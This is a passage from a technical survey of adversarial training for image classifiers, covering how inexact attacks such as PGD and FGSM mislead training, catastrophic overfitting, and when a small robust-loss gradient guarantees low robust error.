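Near a tie, the gradient norm can also stay large close to a minimum, as the previous section showed for Φ(θ) = |θ|. This is the robust loss when f(θ, δ) = δθ and δ runs from −1 to 1. If training starts at θ = 0.001 and takes steps of 0.1, θ alternates forever between 0.001 and −0.099, and the measured gradient always has norm 1.

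### When the attack misses the worst case

Danskin's theorem also requires an exact solution to the inner maximisation, which PGD does not guarantee. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, but says adversarial training works well in practice against the kind of perturbation it trains on. Mądry and colleagues concede a similar point and note that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. However, that loss also depends on the attack, so it can fall while Φ rises.

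An example from *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows how a failed attack can stop training. A network that outputs ReLU(θx) is trained with squared error on a single example, x = 0 with target 0. θ starts at 1, and the attacker can move x anywhere between −1 and 1. The worst input is x = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2. At x = 0, the loss and its gradients with respect to x and θ are all zero, so an attack that starts there never moves and training never changes θ. The loss and gradients are also zero at every negative x, so PGD from a random starting point fails half the time. With ten random starting points, it would fail only about once in a thousand attempts.

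A failed attack can also move the parameters in the wrong direction. This happens in the previous section's example from Ostrovskii and colleagues, where f(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3, δ lies between −2 and 2, and the robust loss is lowest at θ = 1.

Suppose training starts at this best value and each attack climbs the loss in small steps from δ = 0. For θ between 0 and 1, the climb ends at a local maximum, δ = √θ. The parameter gradient there is also √θ, which is positive, so training lowers θ. But for θ below 1, the worst perturbation is δ = −2, where the gradient is −2, so training should raise θ.

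| θ | Perturbation found | Loss found | Measured gradient | True robust loss | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | None (kink) |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 2.17 | −2 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 2.59 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 | −2 |

As θ falls from 1 to 0, the measured loss and the measured gradient both go to zero, which looks like perfect convergence, but the true robust loss quadruples. The measured gradient is also misleading at θ = 1, the true minimum. The perturbations 1 and −2 tie there, with gradients of 1 and −2, so the measured norm is at least 1 even with an exact attack.

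Random starting points help but don't solve the problem. If the attack starts at a uniformly random point between −2 and 2, it sometimes reaches δ = −2, which gives the correct gradient. But the average measured gradient is still zero at θ ≈ 0.69, where the robust loss is about 1.29, nearly twice the minimum, and its true gradient is −2.

A test for joint stationarity, meaning that both players' partial derivatives vanish, can also reject an optimal parameter. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example f(θ, δ) = 0.2θδ − cos δ, with θ between −1 and 1 and δ between −2π and 2π. The best parameter is θ = 0, where the worst perturbations are π and −π, each with a loss of 1. The parameter gradients at these perturbations are about 0.63 and −0.63, so neither pair (θ, δ) is jointly stationary. The parameter is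 still optimal because moving it either way raises the loss at one of the two perturbations. Both partial derivatives vanish only at (0, 0), where the attacker has chosen the least harmful perturbation, with a loss of −1.

Jin and colleagues also bound the effect of an imperfect attack, without assuming that the loss is concave in δ. They assume that every attack gets within e of the highest possible loss and that the gradients of f change at a rate of at most ℓ. The expected squared gradient norm of the Moreau envelope, the smoothed version of Φ, is then at most the sum of a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps and a constant term, 4ℓe. If ℓ = 100, getting the constant term down to 0.01 requires every attack to come within 0.000025 of the highest possible loss, and PGD provides no way to confirm that it has.

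### Measuring how well an attack has converged

FOSC, the estimate by Wang and colleagues of how much more an attack could gain, is meant to check the attack without knowing the worst loss. They tested it on an eight-layer network they had trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD-10. They attacked the test images with PGD-10 and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. As FOSC decreased, the network's accuracy fell and its loss rose, both roughly linearly.

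FOSC also distinguished between training runs better than the loss did. When Wang and colleagues varied the PGD step size, steps of ε/2 and ε/4 produced the most robust models. In those runs, the FOSC values at the end of training were more concentrated near zero, while the loss distributions hardly differed between runs.

Their next result fits less well with the idea that more accurate attacks are always better. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs improved the final robustness and raised the share of late-training attacks with a FOSC of at most 0.1 from under 30% to over 35%. Their theorem, by contrast, gives a better bound when the attacks are more accurate throughout training, and assumes that every attack meets the tolerance.

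These findings led to dynamic training, the method described in the previous section. The table gives accuracies in per cent. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps, and C&W is an attack that directly reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers | Standard adversarial | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
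| Eight layers | Dynamic | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| Wide residual network | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Wide residual network | Dynamic | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

Dynamic training improved accuracy by 2.4 and 2.9 percentage points under PGD-20, but by only 0.9 and 0.5 under C&W. It therefore helped mostly against an attack much like the one used in training. On the wide network, an earlier method that increases the number of PGD steps as training proceeds was 0.3 points more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' method under PGD-20, but 4.5 points less accurate under C&W.

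A low FOSC does not prove that an attack is strong, because FOSC is zero wherever the input gradient vanishes. A network that gives the correct label a probability very close to 1 has a tiny input gradient, because cross-entropy is almost flat there. The unaltered image then has a FOSC near zero, even if an adversarial example lies elsewhere in the box. Multiplying the loss by 10 also multiplies FOSC by 10, so FOSC is more useful for comparing attacks on one model than for comparing models.

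### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is the clearest example in real networks of a training attack that stops finding the worst case. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. They then tested the last checkpoint and the one that performed best on held-out validation images. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

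| Test images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.96% | 75.43% |
| FGSM | 94.26% | 94.22% |
| PGD-10 | 42.64% | 1.49% |
| APGD | 41.56% | 0.00% |

The last checkpoint has no robustness left, but its accuracy under FGSM is almost the same as the best checkpoint's, so testing only with the training attack would not have revealed the failure. The network also does better on FGSM images than on clean ones, even though an attack should make images harder to classify. Mądry and colleagues saw similar overfitting and attribute it to label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation and produces a very restricted set of perturbations, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation itself.

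To see how this can happen, consider how the loss changes between the clean image and the corner that FGSM chooses. Let t be the fraction of the way to that corner, and suppose the loss is

4Mt(1 − t),

where M is a positive number that depends on the network's weights. At t = 0 the loss slopes upwards, so FGSM goes all the way to t = 1, where the loss is back at zero. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget goes to t = 0.25 and then to t = 0.5, where it finds the peak, M.

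The FGSM loss and its gradient with respect to M are both zero whatever M is, so nothing discourages the network from making M larger. The highest loss along this path is M, whose gradient with respect to M is 1. A network can therefore reduce the FGSM loss either by becoming robust throughout the box or by bending the loss so that FGSM overshoots the dangerous region, and FGSM training rewards both equally.

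Most remedies try to prevent this bending or detect its effects early. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) started each FGSM step from a random point in the box. They also tested the network with PGD during training so they could stop when its robustness collapsed. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that random starting points do not prevent the collapse at larger budgets, and that it can occur even in a network with a single convolutional layer. They added a penalty that keeps the input gradients at an image and at a random nearby point pointing in similar directions. If the gradient hardly turns within the box, a single step reaches nearly the worst corner. The penalty adds computation because training must differentiate the input gradient itself.

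Later work looked for ways to get the same effect with less computation. *Make Some Noise* (De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) adds stronger random noise before the FGSM step and does not force the result back into the box, which takes about as much computation as plain FGSM training. *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) penalises the bending directly. It picks two random points in the box and a third between them, and penalises the network if the loss at the third point differs from the straight-line prediction from the other two.

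One can also improve the attack. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues add a term to the attacker's loss that uses the network's output on the clean image to find a better gradient direction. This matters most in single-step training, where the attack takes only one gradient step.

The success of these remedies supports the bending explanation. But none of them proves that the attack has found the worst perturbation, so a model trained with them still needs testing with a multi-step attack.

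### Does a small budget make the attack easy?

When the attacker's budget is small, the loss should be nearly linear over the box, so even a simple attack should be enough to find the worst case. In partial support of this, Mądry and colleagues report that FGSM often finds nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD at small budgets.

Ostrovskii and colleagues worked out how small is small enough. Besides the case in the previous section, where training can ignore the attacker entirely, they consider an attacker who maximises a linear approximation (k = 1) or a quadratic approximation (k = 2) of the loss. Stationarity for the approximate problem implies stationarity for the true one, up to constant factors, if the Euclidean diameter of the attacker's set is at most of order

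max{ (k + 1) · (τ²/(L_θθ ρₖ))^(1/(k+1)), τ/L_θx }.

L_θθ and L_θx are the limits on the parameter gradient from the previous section, and ρₖ limits how fast the k-th derivative of the loss changes with the perturbation.

With τ = 0.1, L_θθ = 20 and L_θx = 10, as before, and ρₖ = 10, the formula gives a maximum diameter of 0.014 for the linear approximation and 0.11 for the quadratic one, ignoring numerical constants. The CIFAR-10 box at ε = 8/255 has a diameter of about 3.5, roughly 250 times too large for the linear approximation and 30 times too large for the quadratic one. The quadratic method also requires the attacker's set to be a Euclidean ball instead of a box, and the computation it needs grows as τ^(−13/3).

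These constants are only illustrative, and ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumptions. Ostrovskii and colleagues show that their limits on the diameter are nearly the best possible, but their proof uses specially constructed functions. So the theorem shows only that a budget of 8/255 is probably too large for a general guarantee, not that PGD fails at that budget.

Whether a perturbation budget is small enough for a one-step attack depends on how sharply the loss curves within it, and this changes during training. In the FGSM experiment, the best checkpoint scored 41.56% under APGD, not far below the 44.36% of the best checkpoint from PGD-10 training. A one-step attack with ε = 8/255 was therefore nearly good enough at that stage. Further training moved the weights to a region where the same attack at the same budget was useless.

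### A linear model with an exact attack

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so the attacker can find it. Training can still fail if the defender responds to each attack in the wrong way. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) study a version of adversarial training in which the attacker and defender take turns making the best response to the other's last move. They prove that this process may not converge, even for a linear classifier, and that the classifier can keep relying on non-robust features, whose link to the label the attacker can reverse.

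Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, a feature has an average value of 0.05y, and an attacker can change the feature by up to 0.1. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the exact attack subtracts 0.1y and the average becomes −0.05y. A classifier refitted to the attacked data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then adds 0.1y to the original feature, which makes the average 0.15y, and the next classifier goes back to a positive weight. The weight keeps switching sign indefinitely, and every classifier uses a feature that it should ignore.

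Balcan and her co-authors also prove that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and that the classifier there is robust. In the example, the attacker at equilibrium subtracts exactly 0.05y, so the feature carries no information and its best weight is zero. Once the weight is zero, every perturbation of this feature is equally harmless, so the attacker has no reason to choose 0.05y. An attack that always moves by the full budget never chooses it.

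The result applies to a defender who refits the classifier completely after each attack, whereas ordinary adversarial training takes a small gradient step. In the example, small steps of constant size would make the weight jump back and forth across zero by about one step, as with |θ|, even if every attack were exact. Gradually shrinking the steps would bring the weight to zero, because the robust loss of a linear classifier is convex.

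## When a stationary point has a low robust loss

When the attack always finds the worst perturbation, training follows the exact gradient of Φ. Even then, some stationary points are no better than guessing, but for a few kinds of model, a small gradient guarantees low robust error on the training data.

### A stationary network that has learned nothing

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. For an image x, the hidden layer computes h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and the output layer computes ten class scores, z = W₂h + b₂. The training set contains the same number of images from each class.

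If every parameter is zero, h and z are both zero for every image, so each class gets a probability of 0.1. The cross-entropy loss is then ln 10, or about 2.303, whatever the attacker does. Since all the scores tie, the network predicts the same class every time, and its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%.

To find the gradient, start with the gradient of the loss with respect to the ten scores. For a single example this vector, g, is −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the other nine. Backpropagation turns it into gradients for the parameters:

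- For W₂, the gradient is ghᵀ, which is zero because h is zero.
- For W₁ and b₁, the gradient has W₂ᵀg as a factor, which is zero because W₂ is zero.
- For b₂, the gradient is g itself, which is not zero for any single example. But each class is the correct one for a tenth of the examples, so its average is 0.1 × (−0.9) + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

None of this depends on the image, so it holds for every perturbation. All perturbations therefore tie, but this tie does not produce a kink like those in the previous section. When the parameters move a distance r from zero, W₂ and h are both of order r, so the hidden layer changes the scores only by order r². To first order, Φ depends only on b₂, and its slope in b₂ is zero at this point. So ∇Φ is exactly zero for any budget. The input gradient is also zero, so the network and any perturbation are jointly stationary.

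Gradient descent that starts at this point never leaves it, although it is usually a saddle point rather than a minimum. Changing W₁ and W₂ together in a suitable direction lowers the loss, unless the attacker can hide the differences between the classes. In practice, training starts from small random weights, which can still be close enough to zero to cause problems.

### Large budgets and constant classifiers

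Liu, Salzmann and colleagues examined this starting region in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020). They computed the loss of CIFAR-10 networks at ten random settings of the weights. The mean loss was 2.3034 without an attack and 2.3071 under an attack with a budget of 8/255. Both are within 0.005 of ln 10, so an untrained network has almost the same loss as a constant classifier.

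For linear classifiers, zero weights provably minimise the robust loss when the budget is large enough. In the extreme case where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat a constant one.

The constant classifier can have the lowest robust loss at smaller budgets too. In the one-weight model of the first section, where a quarter of the labels are wrong, the slope of Φ just to the right of w = 0 is (ε − 0.5)/2. This was −0.2 at ε = 0.1, so training moved away from zero. At ε = 0.6 it is +0.05, and Φ rises to the left as well, so the minimum is now at w = 0, where the model ignores its input. That model gets half the labels right, but any positive w would get three quarters of them right under attack, because the attacker can only move x from 1 to 0.4.

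No such theorem covers deep networks, so Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, using ten-step PGD. Over the first 2,000 batches, larger budgets led to a smaller batch gradient norm, the weights moved less and the robust training error fell more slowly. A small gradient norm at this stage was a sign that the network was still close to its initial weights.

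By the last 2,000 batches the order had reversed. The gradient norm was almost zero for the network trained without an attack, and it was larger for larger attack budgets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to kinks in Φ. But the gradient for the network trained without an attack was that of the ordinary loss, so its near-zero norm has no bearing on Φ.

A network can get stuck permanently if every ReLU unit in one layer outputs zero for all the training images. The layers before it then receive no gradient, and the layers after it receive the same input every time. Only the later layers can still train, and on balanced classes they minimise the loss by giving each class an equal probability. The network then has the same loss and accuracy as the all-zero network, and its gradient is also zero. Adversarial training favours such dead units because the attacker cannot influence their output.

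This happened mainly in narrow networks with large budgets. Liu and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST images of handwritten digits with a budget of ε = 0.4. A black pixel can then rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, so the digits are still distinguishable. Their two narrowest networks failed to train with the full budget from the start, but gave competitive results when the budget rose gradually from zero. Good parameters therefore existed, but training with the full budget did not find them.

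The gradual schedule also helped networks that trained successfully with or without it. It cut a wider MNIST network's robust error under a 50-step PGD attack from 8.6% to 6.6%. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8/255, the best schedule cut robust error under ten-step PGD from 55.0% to 53.5%.

### Changing the gradient without changing the classifier

A low gradient norm need not reflect anything about the classifier. Some networks are scale-invariant, so multiplying all their weights by a positive number c doesn't change their outputs. A simple example is a classifier with the score (w·x)/‖w‖. Batch normalisation has a similar effect in deep networks because it divides a layer's outputs by their standard deviation. This cancels the scale of the weights before it, except for the effect of a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero.

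For such a network Φ(cθ) = Φ(θ). Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives c∇Φ(cθ) = ∇Φ(θ), or

∇Φ(cθ) = ∇Φ(θ)/c.

Multiplying the weights by 1,000 therefore divides the gradient by 1,000, but every prediction stays the same and the same attacks succeed. Any classifier the network can represent, including an untrained one, can meet any tolerance τ by scaling up its weights.

The smaller gradient does slow training. Because the gradient is 1,000 times smaller and the weights are 1,000 times larger, a gradient step needs a learning rate a million times larger to change the enlarged network's predictions as much as before. A tolerance on the gradient norm is therefore meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. Most networks are only partly scale-invariant, because nothing normalises the output of their last layer, but the argument still applies to the gradient with respect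 to the weights of normalised layers. This is also a reason to be cautious about the norms that Liu and colleagues compared, because networks trained with different budgets may have weights of different sizes.

The first section's rescaling of adjacent ReLU layers, which multiplies one layer's weights and biases by c and divides the next layer's weights by c, has a more limited effect. Let G₁ and G₂ be the norms of the two layers' gradients, leaving out the output biases. After rescaling, the combined norm is

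√(G₁²/c² + c²G₂²).

With G₁ = 1 and G₂ = 0.01, the norm is about 1 at c = 1, falls to 0.14 at c = 10 and rises to 10 at c = 1,000. This kind of rescaling can make the norm arbitrarily large but cannot reduce it below √(2G₁G₂), which is 0.14 here. It can therefore make a nearly stationary network look far from stationary, but it cannot make every network look stationary.

### A linear model where a small gradient is enough

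For a linear classifier on well-separated data, a small gradient does guarantee few robust errors on the training set. Let the score be w·x, with labels +1 and −1 and logistic loss. Suppose that some vector u of length 1 separates the data with margin γ under every allowed perturbation:

yᵢ u·(xᵢ + δ) ≥ γ for every example i and every allowed δ.

Training does not need to know u, which only has to exist. Let δᵢ be the worst perturbation of example i for the current weights w, and let pᵢ be the probability that the model then gives to the wrong label:

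pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(yᵢ w·(xᵢ + δᵢ))).

Differentiating the loss gives

∇Φ(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ + δᵢ).

Now take the component of the downhill direction, −∇Φ, along u. By the margin assumption,

−u·∇Φ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ yᵢ u·(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≥ γ · (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ.

Since u has length 1, the left-hand side is at most ‖∇Φ(w)‖. The average of the pᵢ is therefore at most ‖∇Φ(w)‖/γ. If the attack fools the model on example i, the wrong label has a probability of at least one half, so the share of fooled examples is at most twice the average of the pᵢ:

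robust training error ≤ 2‖∇Φ(w)‖/γ.

With γ = 0.1 and a gradient norm of 0.001, the robust training error is at most 2%. With 50,000 training examples, a norm below 0.000001 guarantees no robust training errors, because the bound is then less than one example.

The proof works because the gradients of different examples cannot cancel. Each fooled example contributes at least γ/2 to the downhill slope along u, and no example contributes a negative amount. In the all-zero network, by contrast, the examples' gradients with respect to b₂ cancel exactly. The gradients also cancel at the one-weight model's stationary point, w ≈ 0.94, because its mislabelled examples make the data impossible to separate.

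Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove a similar inequality for the exponential loss, exp(−yw·x). The slope of this loss equals its value, so the result is even simpler. If γ is again the margin that remains under attack, then

‖∇Φ(w)‖ ≥ γΦ(w).

The gradient can therefore be small only if the robust loss is small. For logistic loss, this holds only once no examples are misclassified, because the slope levels off at 1 for badly misclassified examples while the loss keeps growing. If the gradient norm is below γ/(2n), then every pᵢ is below one half and Φ is at most 1.4‖∇Φ‖/γ.

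Zero weights are not a stationary point here. At w = 0 every pᵢ is one half, so the slope along u is at least γ/2. The linear model has no hidden layer that could make the gradient zero.

The inequality for the gradient holds for any allowed perturbations, not just the worst ones. So if the attack returns weaker perturbations, the gradient measured there still limits the share of examples on which that attack succeeds, but not the share on which a better attack would succeed.

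The strongest assumption is that some u exists. Even without an attacker, no linear function of the pixels comes close to separating photographs of frogs from photographs of trucks. Li and colleagues show that when the attacker's budget is too large for any linear separation, the robust loss has a unique finite minimum. The gradient can then shrink to zero even though the best available classifier still makes robust errors.

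### Very wide networks

A very wide neural network is nearly linear in its weights as long as they stay close to their random starting values. Each of its many units has to change only slightly to produce a large combined change in the output. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime, the loss at fixed perturbations is almost convex in the weights, and so is its maximum over perturbations, Φ.

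Convexity gives another way to get from a small gradient to a low loss. If Φ is convex, then for any reference weights θ*,

Φ(θ) ≤ Φ(θ*) + ‖∇Φ(θ)‖ · ‖θ − θ*‖.

For example, if some θ* at a distance of 10 from θ has a robust loss of 0.05, a gradient norm of 0.001 at θ guarantees a robust loss of at most 0.06. This guarantee requires good weights near the starting point, and much of the work in this area goes into proving that they exist.

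Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, were the first to apply this approach to adversarial training. They could not bound the gradient below by the loss, as earlier proofs for ordinary training had done. Their result allows any attack algorithm, and an attack's output can jump as the weights change, so the loss on attacked images need not even be continuous. They therefore bounded the loss directly, with an argument from online learning:

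1. At each step the attack chooses perturbations, which define a loss for that step. As a function of the weights, with the perturbations held fixed, this loss is nearly convex.
2. For a sequence of convex losses, gradient descent does almost as well on average as any fixed θ* near the start, even if an opponent chooses the losses.
3. The loss of θ* at each step cannot exceed its robust loss Φ(θ*), because no attack does more damage than the worst case.
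4. So if some θ* near the start has a low robust loss, the average loss on attacked images during training is low too.

The theorem guarantees a low loss under the attack used in training, and that loss may be much lower than Φ. Gao and colleagues point out that if training uses PGD, their theorem guarantees only that PGD cannot successfully attack the trained model. Their definition of an attack includes one that leaves every image unchanged. With that attack, the theorem describes ordinary training and guarantees a low loss on clean images.

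For deep ReLU networks, the result of Gao and colleagues requires a width of order R⁹H¹⁶/e⁷, where e is the target for the loss, H is the number of layers and R measures how far the weights may move. With H = 3, R = 1 and e = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is about 4 × 10¹⁴ units per layer. Halving e multiplies the width by 128. Their algorithm also moves the weights back towards their initial values whenever they move too far, which ordinary training does not do.

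For two-layer networks with smooth activations, that extra step is unnecessary and the width falls to order R⁴/e². But Gao and colleagues assume that a robust classifier exists within the class of functions such networks can approximate near their starting weights. The R needed to reach it may be very large. In the case they work out explicitly, the width grows exponentially with the number of input values.

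*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) removed this exponential dependence for two-layer ReLU networks. The proof scales all images to length 1 and assumes that any two training images are at least D apart, with D more than twice the attacker's Euclidean budget ρ. It then constructs a robust network near the initial weights. For each training image, this network contains a function that is close to 1 around that image and close to 0 around the others. The network's output is the sum of these functions, weighted by the labels. The width is polynomial in the number of input values and in (n/e)^(1/s), where s = D(D − 2ρ).

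The quantity (n/e)^(1/s) is reasonable when the images are far apart, but it grows rapidly when some are close together. With D = 0.3 and ρ = 0.05, s is 0.06, and for 50,000 images and e = 0.1 the quantity is about 10⁹⁵. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between 500 CIFAR-10 images and suggest leaving out the small fraction that lie very close to another image.

The construction memorises a region around each training image and works even when the labels are randomly shuffled, so it cannot explain robustness on new images. The theorem of Wang and colleagues has the same limitation.

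Robust fitting does seem to require some extra capacity. Gao and colleagues compare the VC dimension needed for ordinary and robust fitting. The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Some networks can fit any n points with a VC dimension of order n ln n. A class that can robustly fit any n well-separated points needs at least order nd, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, these figures are about 540,000 and 150 million, ignoring constants. The second is still far below what the convergence theorems require.

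Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, study two-layer networks of any width, with any bounded starting weights. The networks use leaky ReLU units, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs instead of a slope of zero, so no unit can become permanently inactive. But they assume that a linear classifier separates the data with a margin larger than the attacker's budget, and they acknowledge that such data do not require a neural network.

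Mianjy and Arora's proof is similar to that of the linear bound above. It shows that the average slope of the loss, the counterpart of the average pᵢ, becomes small, and then uses the fact that the slope is at least one half wherever the model is wrong. It also covers the attack, which Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do not analyse. The attacker maximises −ln(1 + exp(m)) instead of ln(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the score for the correct label. Both functions increase as m falls, so the worst perturbation is the same. But where the model is confidently right, the usual loss is nearly flat and the new function is steep, so PGD does not stall there. Mianjy and Arora prove that PGD on the new function finds an attack nearly as effective as the best one, provided the best one fools the model by more than a small amount.

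The resulting guarantee covers new data and all sufficiently effective attacks, but it requires many steps. In the linear case, with inputs of length at most 1, a margin of 0.15 and a budget of 0.05, the formula gives about 140 million steps to reduce the expected robust error to 2%, and each step uses a fresh example.

| Result | Main assumption about the data | Width | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
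| Gao and colleagues, deep ReLU | Allowed regions of differently labelled images do not overlap | R⁹H¹⁶/e⁷, and at least d² | Loss under the training attack within e of the best Φ near the start |
| Gao and colleagues, two-layer smooth | The same, and a robust classifier exists in the kernel's function class | R⁴/e² | Loss under the training attack at most e |
| Zhang and colleagues, two-layer ReLU | Images at least D > 2ρ apart | Polynomial in d and (n/e)^(1/s) | Loss under the training attack at most e |
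| Mianjy and Arora, two-layer leaky ReLU | Linearly separable, with a margin above the budget | Any | Expected error on new data at most 2e, counting only sufficiently effective attacks |

(The widths in the table leave out constants.)

None of these theorems covers a ResNet trained on photographs. Such a network has hundreds of units or channels per layer rather than trillions, and its data are not linearly separable. Training also changes all of its layers, whereas the theorems fix the output layer and, in the deep case, the input layer too. No theorem can show that every stationary point of a ReLU network has a low robust loss, because the all-zero network is a stationary point with a high robust loss. A useful theorem would have to show that training from a random start avoids such points, but in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, training narrow networks sometimes failed to avoid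 them.

### When the gradient vanishes before the margin is large

On separable data, the loss can approach zero without reaching it. Once a linear classifier gets every example right, multiplying its weights by 10 doesn't change its predictions but makes it more confident, which lowers both the loss and the gradient. Training therefore increases the weights indefinitely. The direction of the weights determines the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, and the direction may improve much more slowly than the gradient shrinks.

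An example from Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, shows how slow this can be in ordinary training. There is a single example, x = (1, 0), with label +1. Gradient descent on the logistic loss starts from w = (0, c) with a step size of 1. The best possible margin is 1, which requires the second weight to be negligible compared with the first. But the second input value is zero, so the second weight never changes, and the first grows only like ln t after t steps. With c = 10, the example works out as follows:

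| Steps | First weight | Gradient norm | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 0.000000001 | 0.90 |

After 100 steps the gradient norm of the ordinary loss is only 0.01, yet an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 can flip the prediction. This is consistent with the linear bound, because the robust loss for that budget has a gradient norm of about 0.65 at the same weights.

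Adversarial training follows that larger gradient. It also reduces the second weight, because the attacker can exploit any weight on the second input value. Adversarial training reaches a margin of 0.5 in six steps, while ordinary training takes about 320 steps from the same start and with the same step size.

Charles and colleagues prove this advantage for linearly separable data in general, if the budget α is smaller than the best possible margin. With logistic loss and small enough steps, the robust loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. Once it is below (ln 2)/n, the attack cannot cause an error on any training example, so the margin is at least α. This takes a number of steps polynomial in n and in the inverse of the gap between α and the best margin, while ordinary gradient descent can need exponentially many.

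This result depends on the gradient steps. Charles and colleagues also consider a defender who, in each round, picks any classifier that separates all the original and adversarial examples so far. In the worst case, the margin stays small for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension. As in the game that Balcan and colleagues studied, an exact attack is not enough for robustness if the defender responds badly.

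In their experiments on 102 synthetic points and on two species from the Iris flower data set, adversarial training quickly reached a margin of α and then slowed. Beyond that margin, the training attack cannot make the model misclassify any example, so the robust loss and its gradient shrink toward zero, as the ordinary loss and its gradient do. A small ∇Φ is then evidence of robustness to perturbations up to the training budget, but not to much larger ones.

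Li and colleagues showed that in adversarial training with the exponential loss, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin if the Euclidean budget is below the best margin. The error shrinks at a rate of about 1/√T over T steps, compared with 1/ln T for ordinary training. After a million steps, these rates give 0.001 and 0.07, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But getting the faster rate means choosing the budget according to the number of steps, which requires knowing the best margin fairly precisely.

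For nonlinear networks, there is now a proof that ordinary training can be just as slow. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed perhaps the smallest interesting case, a network with two ReLU units and two training points. The points are x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1, and the output is

ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

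The best decision boundary is at x = 0, which gives a margin of 1. For almost all starting weights that already classify both points well enough, gradient descent on the exponential loss provably approaches this boundary, but the margin's shortfall from 1 shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

The reason lies in the formula for the boundary, which after an initial phase is at

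x = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows like ln t. Suppose w₁ = 2.5, w₂ = −0.5, both biases are zero and the step size is 0.05. The boundary starts exactly at the centre, 0, where the margin is largest. Over the first 500 steps, training moves it to about 0.17 because the two units learn at different speeds. After a million steps the gradient norm has fallen to 0.00002, but the boundary has returned only to 0.08. Getting it within 0.01 of the centre would take around 10⁴⁴ steps.

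Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with a standard random initialisation, and 2,368 of them reached a low training loss. They calculate that in about 10% of successful runs the numerator is at least 1, as in this example. They also think larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, but have not proved it.

In larger networks, the limit may be less robust than it could be, even though the loss has gone to zero. For the type of ReLU network that Smorodinsky and colleagues consider, earlier work had shown that training with infinitely small steps leads to a stationary point of another problem, maximising the margin for weights of a given size. Such a point need not have the largest margin, and they cite two papers that followed that work with examples in which it is provably not the most robust solution.

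## What the value of the robust loss guarantees

Getting from a low loss to few errors takes almost no assumptions, whereas the theorems about separable data and wide networks needed strong ones to get from a small gradient to a low loss. If a classifier outputs class probabilities, a low enough Φ limits its robust error, whatever its architecture or training. But an upper limit on Φ is hard to find, because an attack might miss the worst perturbation.

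### From a low loss to few errors

Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Suppose some allowed perturbation makes the model choose another class. That class has a probability of at least p, and the two probabilities add up to at most 1. So p is at most one half, and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. Every example that an attacker can fool therefore adds at least 0.693 to the sum of the worst-case losses, and no example adds less than zero. Dividing by the number of examples gives

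robust error(θ) ≤ Φ(θ) / ln 2.

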